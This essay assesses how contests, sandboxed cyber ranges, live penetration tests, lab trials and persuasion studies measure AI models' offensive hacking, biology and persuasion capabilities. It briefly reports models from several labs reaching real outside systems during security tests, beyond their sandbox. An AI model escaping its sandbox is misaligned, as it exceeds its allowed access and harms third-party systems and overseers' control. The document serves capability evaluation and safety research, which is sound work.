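The attacks may not have been equal either. In the final, two veterans used Claude Code to help them attack mainly the AI team, while their colleagues attacked the students. A different pair might have done more or less damage.

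The agents finished in the lower half of the final even though most of the known differences favoured them, so it is fairly safe to conclude that in April 2026 this system was worse at the contest than the best student teams. The final had a stronger field than the regional, where Claude came fifth, so the result does not show that Claude had failed to improve since then.

### Human teams that bring their own agents

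Many of the human teams that serve as the baseline in mixed contests now use AI themselves. At Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 54 teams registered accounts for AI agents. Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100 had one. More teams may have used agents, since a player can run one from an ordinary account.

This does not show that agents put those teams at the top, because strong teams may simply have adopted agents sooner, as Hack The Box acknowledges. The number of teams that finished every task rose from three in 2025 to 15 in 2026, but the tasks also changed.

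The change was larger at BSidesSF, a San Francisco contest with easy to medium tasks. According to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), only one team came close to solving every task in 2025, but 16 did in 2026, and the top ten had fully automated the work. The winners ran several models in parallel and used another model to pass useful discoveries between them. The security tester who wrote the account came fifth in 2025, competing alone, and estimated that the same performance without AI would have placed about 75th in 2026.

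The tester ranked lower because the other competitors had improved by using agents, not because the tester had become worse at hacking. An unchanged AI system would fall in the rankings for the same reason.

Codegate's result is similarly ambiguous. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reports that the AI entrant fell short of human strategy and judgement on complex problems, but also that combining several AI models decided who won. If the leading teams relied on such combinations, the AI's 18th place shows only that one agent alone was weaker than skilled people with agents, not how it would have done against those people without AI.

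Teams can also buy a higher place, because the fastest wins when several teams solve every challenge, and running more agents can make a team faster. Debono (2026) argues in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that a Jeopardy scoreboard increasingly measures how much a team can spend on AI. Debono works for OtterSec, a security company that sponsors such contests and has set aside $100,000 for new formats.

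Some organisers have tried to keep a human scoreboard:

- LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans every use of language models, down to automatic code completion.
- UMassCTF (2026) created an "Old Fashioned" division, because some teams disliked using agents but felt they had to in order to keep up.
- Sylvie (2026), in *RITSEC 2026*, describes how the organisers of another contest banned AI and planned the event to make the ban easier to enforce.

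A ban on AI help is hard to enforce when people compete from home. Holding the contest in one room makes enforcement easier, but the field is smaller and less representative. Results from before 2025 come from people who had little help from AI, but solutions to those tasks may be in the models' training data.

Other organisers have accepted the change. South Korea's 2026 AI hacking defence contest, which held its awards ceremony on 2 December, gave its 40 finalist teams a hidden mission to design and build AI agents (안, 2026, *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최*). Such a contest can rank people by how well they use AI, but it provides no baseline for what people can do without it.

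### Have agents solved Jeopardy contests?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues claim, based on CAI's 2025 results, that Jeopardy contests are a solved game. They developed CAI, but their data are detailed enough for others to check the claim.

CAI's developers base much of their case on its highest position during each contest. CAI was sixth after three hours of AI vs Human and finished 20th, or 21st by the developers' count. At Cyber Apocalypse it was 22nd after three hours, when the developers paused it, and finished 859th. CAI could have finished higher had it continued, but 22nd place overstates what it could have done, because most of the contest was still to come and many teams had barely started. The developers nevertheless compare that early position with all 8,129 registered teams to conclude that CAI outperformed 99.7% of them.

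The Dragos contest gives a better idea of CAI's limits. CAI led after about seven hours and reached 10,000 points ten minutes before the fastest human team, but finished sixth. Its developers stopped it halfway through the 48-hour contest, but it had solved nothing since hour 20 and had already run out of tasks it was confident about. It missed two tasks, one of which no team solved. The other was worth 1,000 points, and three human teams probably solved it, since they finished exactly 1,000 points ahead of CAI.

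At UWSP Pointer Overflow, CAI joined on day 51 of a 64-day contest and solved 44 tasks in its first eight and a half hours. It ended with 11,500 points, while the three leading teams each reached 16,000. The developers estimate that CAI would have caught up if it had run for about two more days. The estimate assumes that CAI would have kept solving tasks at the same average rate, although the remaining tasks were probably harder.

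They also write that AI teams solved 95% of the tasks at AI vs Human, while top human teams solved 71%. The 71% figure cannot describe the best human teams, because 19 human teams solved every task.

The claim was therefore wrong about 2025 Jeopardy contests as a whole. CAI missed tasks in all five contests, human teams beat it in at least four of them, and Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier. The claim was much closer to the truth for easy and medium-difficulty contests, and it became more accurate over the following months. At BearcatCTF in 2026, a group of agents worked unattended for 24 hours and solved 40 of 44 tasks, according to its developers' account, Claw Stack's *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* (2026).

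AI has been slower to succeed at harder contests. Include Security reported in April 2026 that AI could not solve most tasks at DEF CON or hxp, another elite contest, without human help. However, agents had apparently solved hxp's cryptography tasks in December 2025. Many contests award more points for tasks that few teams solve, so a handful of tasks that agents cannot solve can still decide the winner.

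By mid-2026, Debono thought publicly available models were better than the average player and could solve medium-hard tasks on the first attempt. Debono expected harder tasks to help organisers only briefly, because a new model might solve a task that took months to write.

Claude's results in the collegiate contests partly support the call by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues for attack-defence contests, since live attackers exposed weaknesses that puzzles had not. But Debono points out that these contests reward more than finding and repairing flaws, such as team size, preparation and the ability to copy rivals' attacks automatically. AI can also speed up some of that work.

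The latest result in the table dates from July 2026. Newer models, including the two from OpenAI that Kovacs describes, are considerably stronger. They would probably do better than the 2025 entrants did at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, where Claude solved no tasks. But their rank would be harder to interpret, because many of the human teams would be using the same models.

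## What sandboxed evaluations of dangerous capability can show

In most dangerous-capability evaluations, one model works alone in a sandbox, a closed set of computers that should keep it away from everyone else's systems. These evaluations therefore don't rank the model against people, as a contest with human teams would. The four premises still apply, in a slightly different form. An estimate of how long a person would need replaces a strong field of human competitors. Success on the tested network has to predict success on other networks. The model's tools and starting position have to resemble an attacker's, and the target has to react as a real organisation would.

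AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has published enough about its cyber ranges to check these premises in some detail.

### Results on two undefended ranges

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, has about 20 machines on four subnets, and the attacker starts with access to the network. A second range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and includes an industrial control system. AISI limits each run to a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

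| Model | Token limit per run | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 100 million | 16 steps on average, no complete run |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 steps on average, 3 of 10 runs complete |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 100 million | 3 of 10 runs complete |
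| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 100 million | 6 of 10 runs complete |

The results at 10 million tokens come from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models. The best single run in that comparison completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. The paper estimates that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 for the whole attack. The run therefore covered only 43% of the attack when measured by expert time, so counting steps makes it look closer to success than it was.

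Two results together suggest that the later version of Mythos Preview is a real improvement. The rise from three complete runs to six could easily be luck, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version also completed Cooling Tower, a range the earlier version had never finished, in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Which human times anyone measured

AISI has given two estimates of how long a person would need to finish The Last Ones, and neither is a measured time. The comparison of seven models uses 14 hours, while the April post on Mythos Preview and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* use about 20. The difference doesn't affect whether a model finished the range, but it matters for any claim that the model did two or three days of expert work.

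AISI's "narrow" suite consists of smaller, self-contained problems much like CTF puzzles. AISI timed human experts on over a third of them, and experts estimated the times for the rest. AISI uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task, in expert time, that the model completes with a given reliability. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had been doubling every 4.7 months.

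If every human time in the suite were double the true value, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would stay the same, because the error cancels in the ratio between two horizons. Similarly, adding a constant to every Elo rating changes no predictions. AISI's figures are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how they compare with people.

Even the trend is reliable only if the errors are about equally large for short and long tasks. The estimates are least certain for the longest tasks, because only six take eight hours or more and AISI has few human completion times for them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite could no longer show how long a task must be before the model starts to fail.

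People are also poor at predicting which tasks will be hard for a model. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, grades the tasks in its FrontierCyber suite by predicted difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the Easy tasks, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy tasks, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Both models solved a larger share of the Hard tasks than of the Medium ones. Predicted difficulty may still separate the hardest tasks from the rest, but it is a weak guide to how hard the others will be.

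### Small budgets, plain tools and few attempts

Several ordinary choices by testers make a model look weaker than it is. The best-measured of these is the token limit. On AISI's ranges, raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps to 16, about the largest gain reported. An attacker needs no skill to get this improvement, only the money for a longer run, and a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI roughly $85.

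Each additional step costs more than the last, because performance rises with the logarithm of the budget. If each tenfold increase adds about six steps, Opus 4.6 would need about $850 a run to average 22 steps. Mythos Preview reached that average two months later without a larger token limit.

AISI sets a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens on its narrow tasks. It acknowledges that this limit, together with its simple agent software, understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks every time under the limit, and the sixth every time without it. AISI keeps the limit because without it the newest models succeed too often to calculate a time horizon. That is a good reason to use the limit when comparing models, but the scores are a poor guide to what an attacker who can pay for more tokens could do.

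Tools can matter even more. RAND, a US research organisation, gave people hacking puzzles and let them use the leading chatbots of August 2025. Even people with some technical background almost never solved the harder puzzles in eight hours. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, which can run commands itself. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. The models had also improved, so the tool does not account for all of the difference. Still, within eight months the 2025 result badly understated what AI could do for an unskilled attacker.

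Testing a model only a few times can also understate what it can do. A model that succeeds in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, and a tester who stopped there might report that it could not do the task. An attacker who made 30 independent attempts would have a 96% chance of at least one success, at a cost of $2,550 if each run cost $85. This calculation assumes that the target does not change between attempts, which is true of a sandbox, but a company that noticed the first attempt might change its defenses.

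### Undefended targets, planted routes and familiar flaws

Other conditions also make a model look stronger than it is, and the most important is probably the absence of defenders. CyberArena's results give some idea of how much this matters. On tasks it had solved alone, GPT-5.6 Sol captured the flag only 52% of the time in the third round against active opponents.

AISI's early ranges also contained a planted chain of flaws that led from the starting point to the goal, so a persistent attacker could be sure that a solution existed. A real network may have no route that a given attacker could find, and a person might sensibly give up on it after a few days.

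Familiar tasks can also inflate a score. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data had included information about these flaws, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. Memory may have contributed to the ExploitBench score, but it can't explain the attacks on unreported flaws.

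### Zero Energy and its missing security team

AISI built Zero Energy to answer some of these objections. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and it has no planted route. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators, and software on each machine that monitors for malicious activity (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*).

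The models started on an attacker's computer with no passwords for the network and had to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research department's systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

The time of about five hours in many headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its median was 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra's was 42.6 hours and $429, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Some coverage also contrasted the five hours with the five months that AISI had spent on the range. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, which doesn't show how long a human attacker would take.

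Zero Energy had automated protection, but no human or AI watched for intrusions or responded to them. The result therefore removes the objection about planted routes but not the one about defenders. If an attack takes a model 15 hours, a security team has that long to notice it.

The range was also easier in some ways than AISI had intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI now treats the runs as if the attacker had started with a foothold. It had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature worked badly in the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

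But parts of the set-up made the attack harder. The models had no internet access. The network was small and new, with no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that give intruders a way into many companies. Better agent software, a larger budget or a person steering the model might also have improved the results. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these differences, so it is not known whether a typical company would be easier or harder to attack than Zero Energy.

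### What a success and a failure support

AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's completion of The Last Ones that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access. Success in such a test establishes that a model can do something under the stated conditions, but failure shows only that it did not do so within the test's limits.

A model's failure in a sandboxed evaluation can be weak evidence that it lacks the capability being tested. When Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range in April, AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never properly tried the industrial part. A later version of the model completed the range. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure at Zero Energy is similarly weak evidence, since AISI thinks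 it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

| Result | Reasonable conclusion | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Complete run on an undefended range with a planted route | The model can attack some small, weak networks alone once it has access | Whether it could break in from outside or avoid a security team |
| Repeated complete runs on a hardened range that nobody watches | It can find a route that nobody planted | Whether defenders would stop it in time |
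| Failure with a small budget or few attempts | It did not succeed within those limits | Whether a little more money or time would be enough |
| Failure in many well-funded attempts with good tools | It is unlikely to succeed alone on a similar target at that price | How it would do on weaker targets or with human help |

Repeated success on a range is stronger evidence only about that range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which implies, with 95% confidence, that its true success rate there is at least 78%. But all 12 runs were on the same network, built by one group of people, with the same router error. One run on each of 12 different networks would have been much better evidence about how the model would perform on a new one.

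A success can also depend on something the testers did not intend. The Astra models had to discover the router error themselves, and real networks contain such errors too, so the result is good evidence that the models can exploit one. It is weaker evidence that they could have got in without it. AISI plans to run separate tests starting from outside the network and from a foothold inside it.

These limits make it hard to decide whether to release a model, because sandbox tests mostly show the least it can do, while its safety depends on the most it could do. OpenAI had to act on Astra before it had a clear answer. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), from 7 August, announced only that the company could no longer rule out the highest level of risk for the model. OpenAI tightened security and paused some internal work on that basis, more than three weeks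 before it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

### Astra's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's rules give a model the top cyber rating, "Critical", if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, with only a high-level goal to work from.

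On 1 September 2026, Astra became the first model to receive this rating. In tests led by experts, it built a chain of attacks on a hardened browser that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control.

These tests used real software that nobody had weakened for the purpose, so they are stronger evidence than tests with a planted route. But OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system, which falls short of "many" critical systems, and does not explain in its announcement how much the experts steered the model. Zero Energy supports the second condition more directly, because the models received only a goal. AISI reached the same view of its results, which came three months after OpenAI's decision.

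Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, was more cautious. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 FrontierCyber tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The tasks use current, off-the-shelf products with no planted flaws, and GPT-6 Astra found several unknown flaws in widely used software, including a database system. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that it had not succeeded against fully hardened targets.

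The two assessments are mostly compatible. Irregular's browser attack worked with the browser's sandbox switched off, whereas OpenAI reported an attack that escaped a sandbox. The testers may have used different browsers, budgets or amounts of expert guidance, and one team's failure does not disprove another team's success. Irregular's result still suggests that attacks on the best-protected systems did not yet succeed routinely.

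Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but barely better on tasks that tested evasion, where Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. If that pattern holds outside Irregular's tasks, scores on ranges without defenders have risen faster than the ability to attack a network that defenders are monitoring.

### Why losing to expert teams does not mean low risk

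Claude's agents came seventh of 11 in the collegiate final in April 2026. Poor results like this offer little reassurance about real attacks, because a contest assigns the attacker an opponent. Even if most real defenders are at least as good as students, criminals can choose to attack those who are not.

Many possible targets are much weaker than a contest team. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sent its own human testers against two real organisations, and they got into both. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that a water utility quickly detected and blocked them, while a government body failed to act on its security alerts. An attacker at the government body would have faced conditions rather like those in AISI's ranges, because nobody responded to the alarms.

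In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) writes that models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic accidentally got into real outside systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most of the models used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords. These incidents show that a sandbox does not always contain the model being tested.

An attacker can tolerate a low success rate if each attempt is cheap. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that anyone can download, did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but AISI put the price of a 100-million-token run at $1.19. An agent that got into only one organisation in 200 would come near the bottom of any expert contest, but at that price each success would cost about $240 in tokens.

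The NCSC has seen something close to this in practice. On 24 November 2026 it reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents, many of them running on cheap open models. The agency said that none of the weaknesses were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers searched for familiar mistakes faster and more thoroughly than people could.

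An attacker can also work alongside the model, but AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker at Zero Energy. In one university contest, a person's advice let an agent solve a task it had failed alone, which suggests that the models' help to an attacker could matter.

A poor contest result is still not evidence of high risk. The NCSC added that the current attacks are noisy and easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of them. Defenders have AI too, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave out how it helps them. A system's loss to experts is good evidence that well-run organisations had some protection against it at the time, but poor evidence about everyone else's protection.

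### ARTEMIS on a live university network

Some researchers have included people in their tests. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* reports that one agent outperformed nine of ten professionals on a working university network. The Stanford-led team built that agent, ARTEMIS, which divides the work among several copies of a model. It found nine valid flaws and came second with 95.2 points, behind a person with 111.4.

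Nobody had built this network as a test, and the professionals searched it with the same kind of computer for about the same ten hours. Readers therefore don't need to estimate how long an expert would have taken or assume that the flaws resemble real ones.

The comparison also showed that ordinary benchmarks can make agents with different abilities look equally dangerous. Two agents running on GPT-5 scored 48.6% and 45.9% on Cybench's fixed puzzles, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the live network, one of them, the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS, scored 53.2 points and came seventh of 15, while the other scored 19.4 and came last.

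The professionals were more reliable. Eight of the ten submitted no false reports, whereas two of the second-placed agent's 11 reports were wrong. The agents also struggled with tasks that needed a mouse. Eight professionals found a serious flaw through a graphical remote-control page, and ARTEMIS missed it. But when modern browsers refused to load an old server's page, the professionals gave up, while ARTEMIS connected from the command line and broke in.

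The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. With enough help, it found each one at least once. It could therefore confirm flaws it had not noticed on its own when given the kind of help a human accomplice could provide.

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 for a professional. The $18 an hour mentioned in the paper's summary was the cost of a version that came seventh.

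This test also lacked a real defence, because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The sample was small, with ten people and one scored run of each agent, and the researchers had designed both the leading agent and the scoring system. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result is a poor guide to how GPT-6.2 Astra would compare with the same professionals.

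AISI has run a smaller test on a real system, its own cloud platform. For less than £150 in tokens, a model found a chain of steps that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. Experienced engineers still had to pick out the important reports, which took more of their time than AISI had expected.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, the usual sandbox test is a set of questions, and leading models have outperformed experts on several such sets. The fear is that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, but making one would require work with real cells and equipment, which question sets don't include.

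In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the laboratory part with 153 people who had little or no experience. They randomly assigned each participant either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. Participants spent eight weeks on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

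The models may still have helped. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit from these models is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is consistent with the data.

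Results on computer-based tasks looked quite different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, somewhat more than threefold. The gain was still large, and anyone who assumed it would carry over to the laboratory would have expected far more than Hong and colleagues found.

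In the laboratory, the models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show physical technique.

In RAND's experience, people with chatbots also did badly at hacking, but an agent soon did the whole job without them because hacking takes place entirely on computers. In the laboratory, a person still had to handle the cells, so better answers could help only as far as that person could use them. A trial with people may therefore go out of date quickly for hacking and more slowly for laboratory work, unless automated laboratories become easy to use. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

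### Persuasion against professional canvassers

Persuasion depends on the target's response more than hacking or biology does, because the whole task is to change someone's mind. A test in which one model tries to persuade another shows how well the first would persuade people only if the second responds as a person would.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) avoided the assumption by using real people on both sides of the comparison. AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary people and elite competitive debaters. The researchers then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted opinions by 6.9 percentage points on average, and AI beat them by a further 5.9 points. A separate experiment compared AI and canvassers at raising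 real money for charity.

This strongly supports a claim that a sandbox could not have established. The comparison group was skilled at the task, and the listeners were free to disagree. The margin over the canvassers had a 95% interval of 4.3 to 7.5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The conditions may still have favoured the AI, because all the conversations were in writing. A model can write a detailed argument in seconds, while a canvasser can't use voice, facial expression or timing. The result is direct evidence about online chats, where a persuasive AI system would often operate anyway, but it does not show that the same system would beat a canvasser on the phone or at someone's front door.
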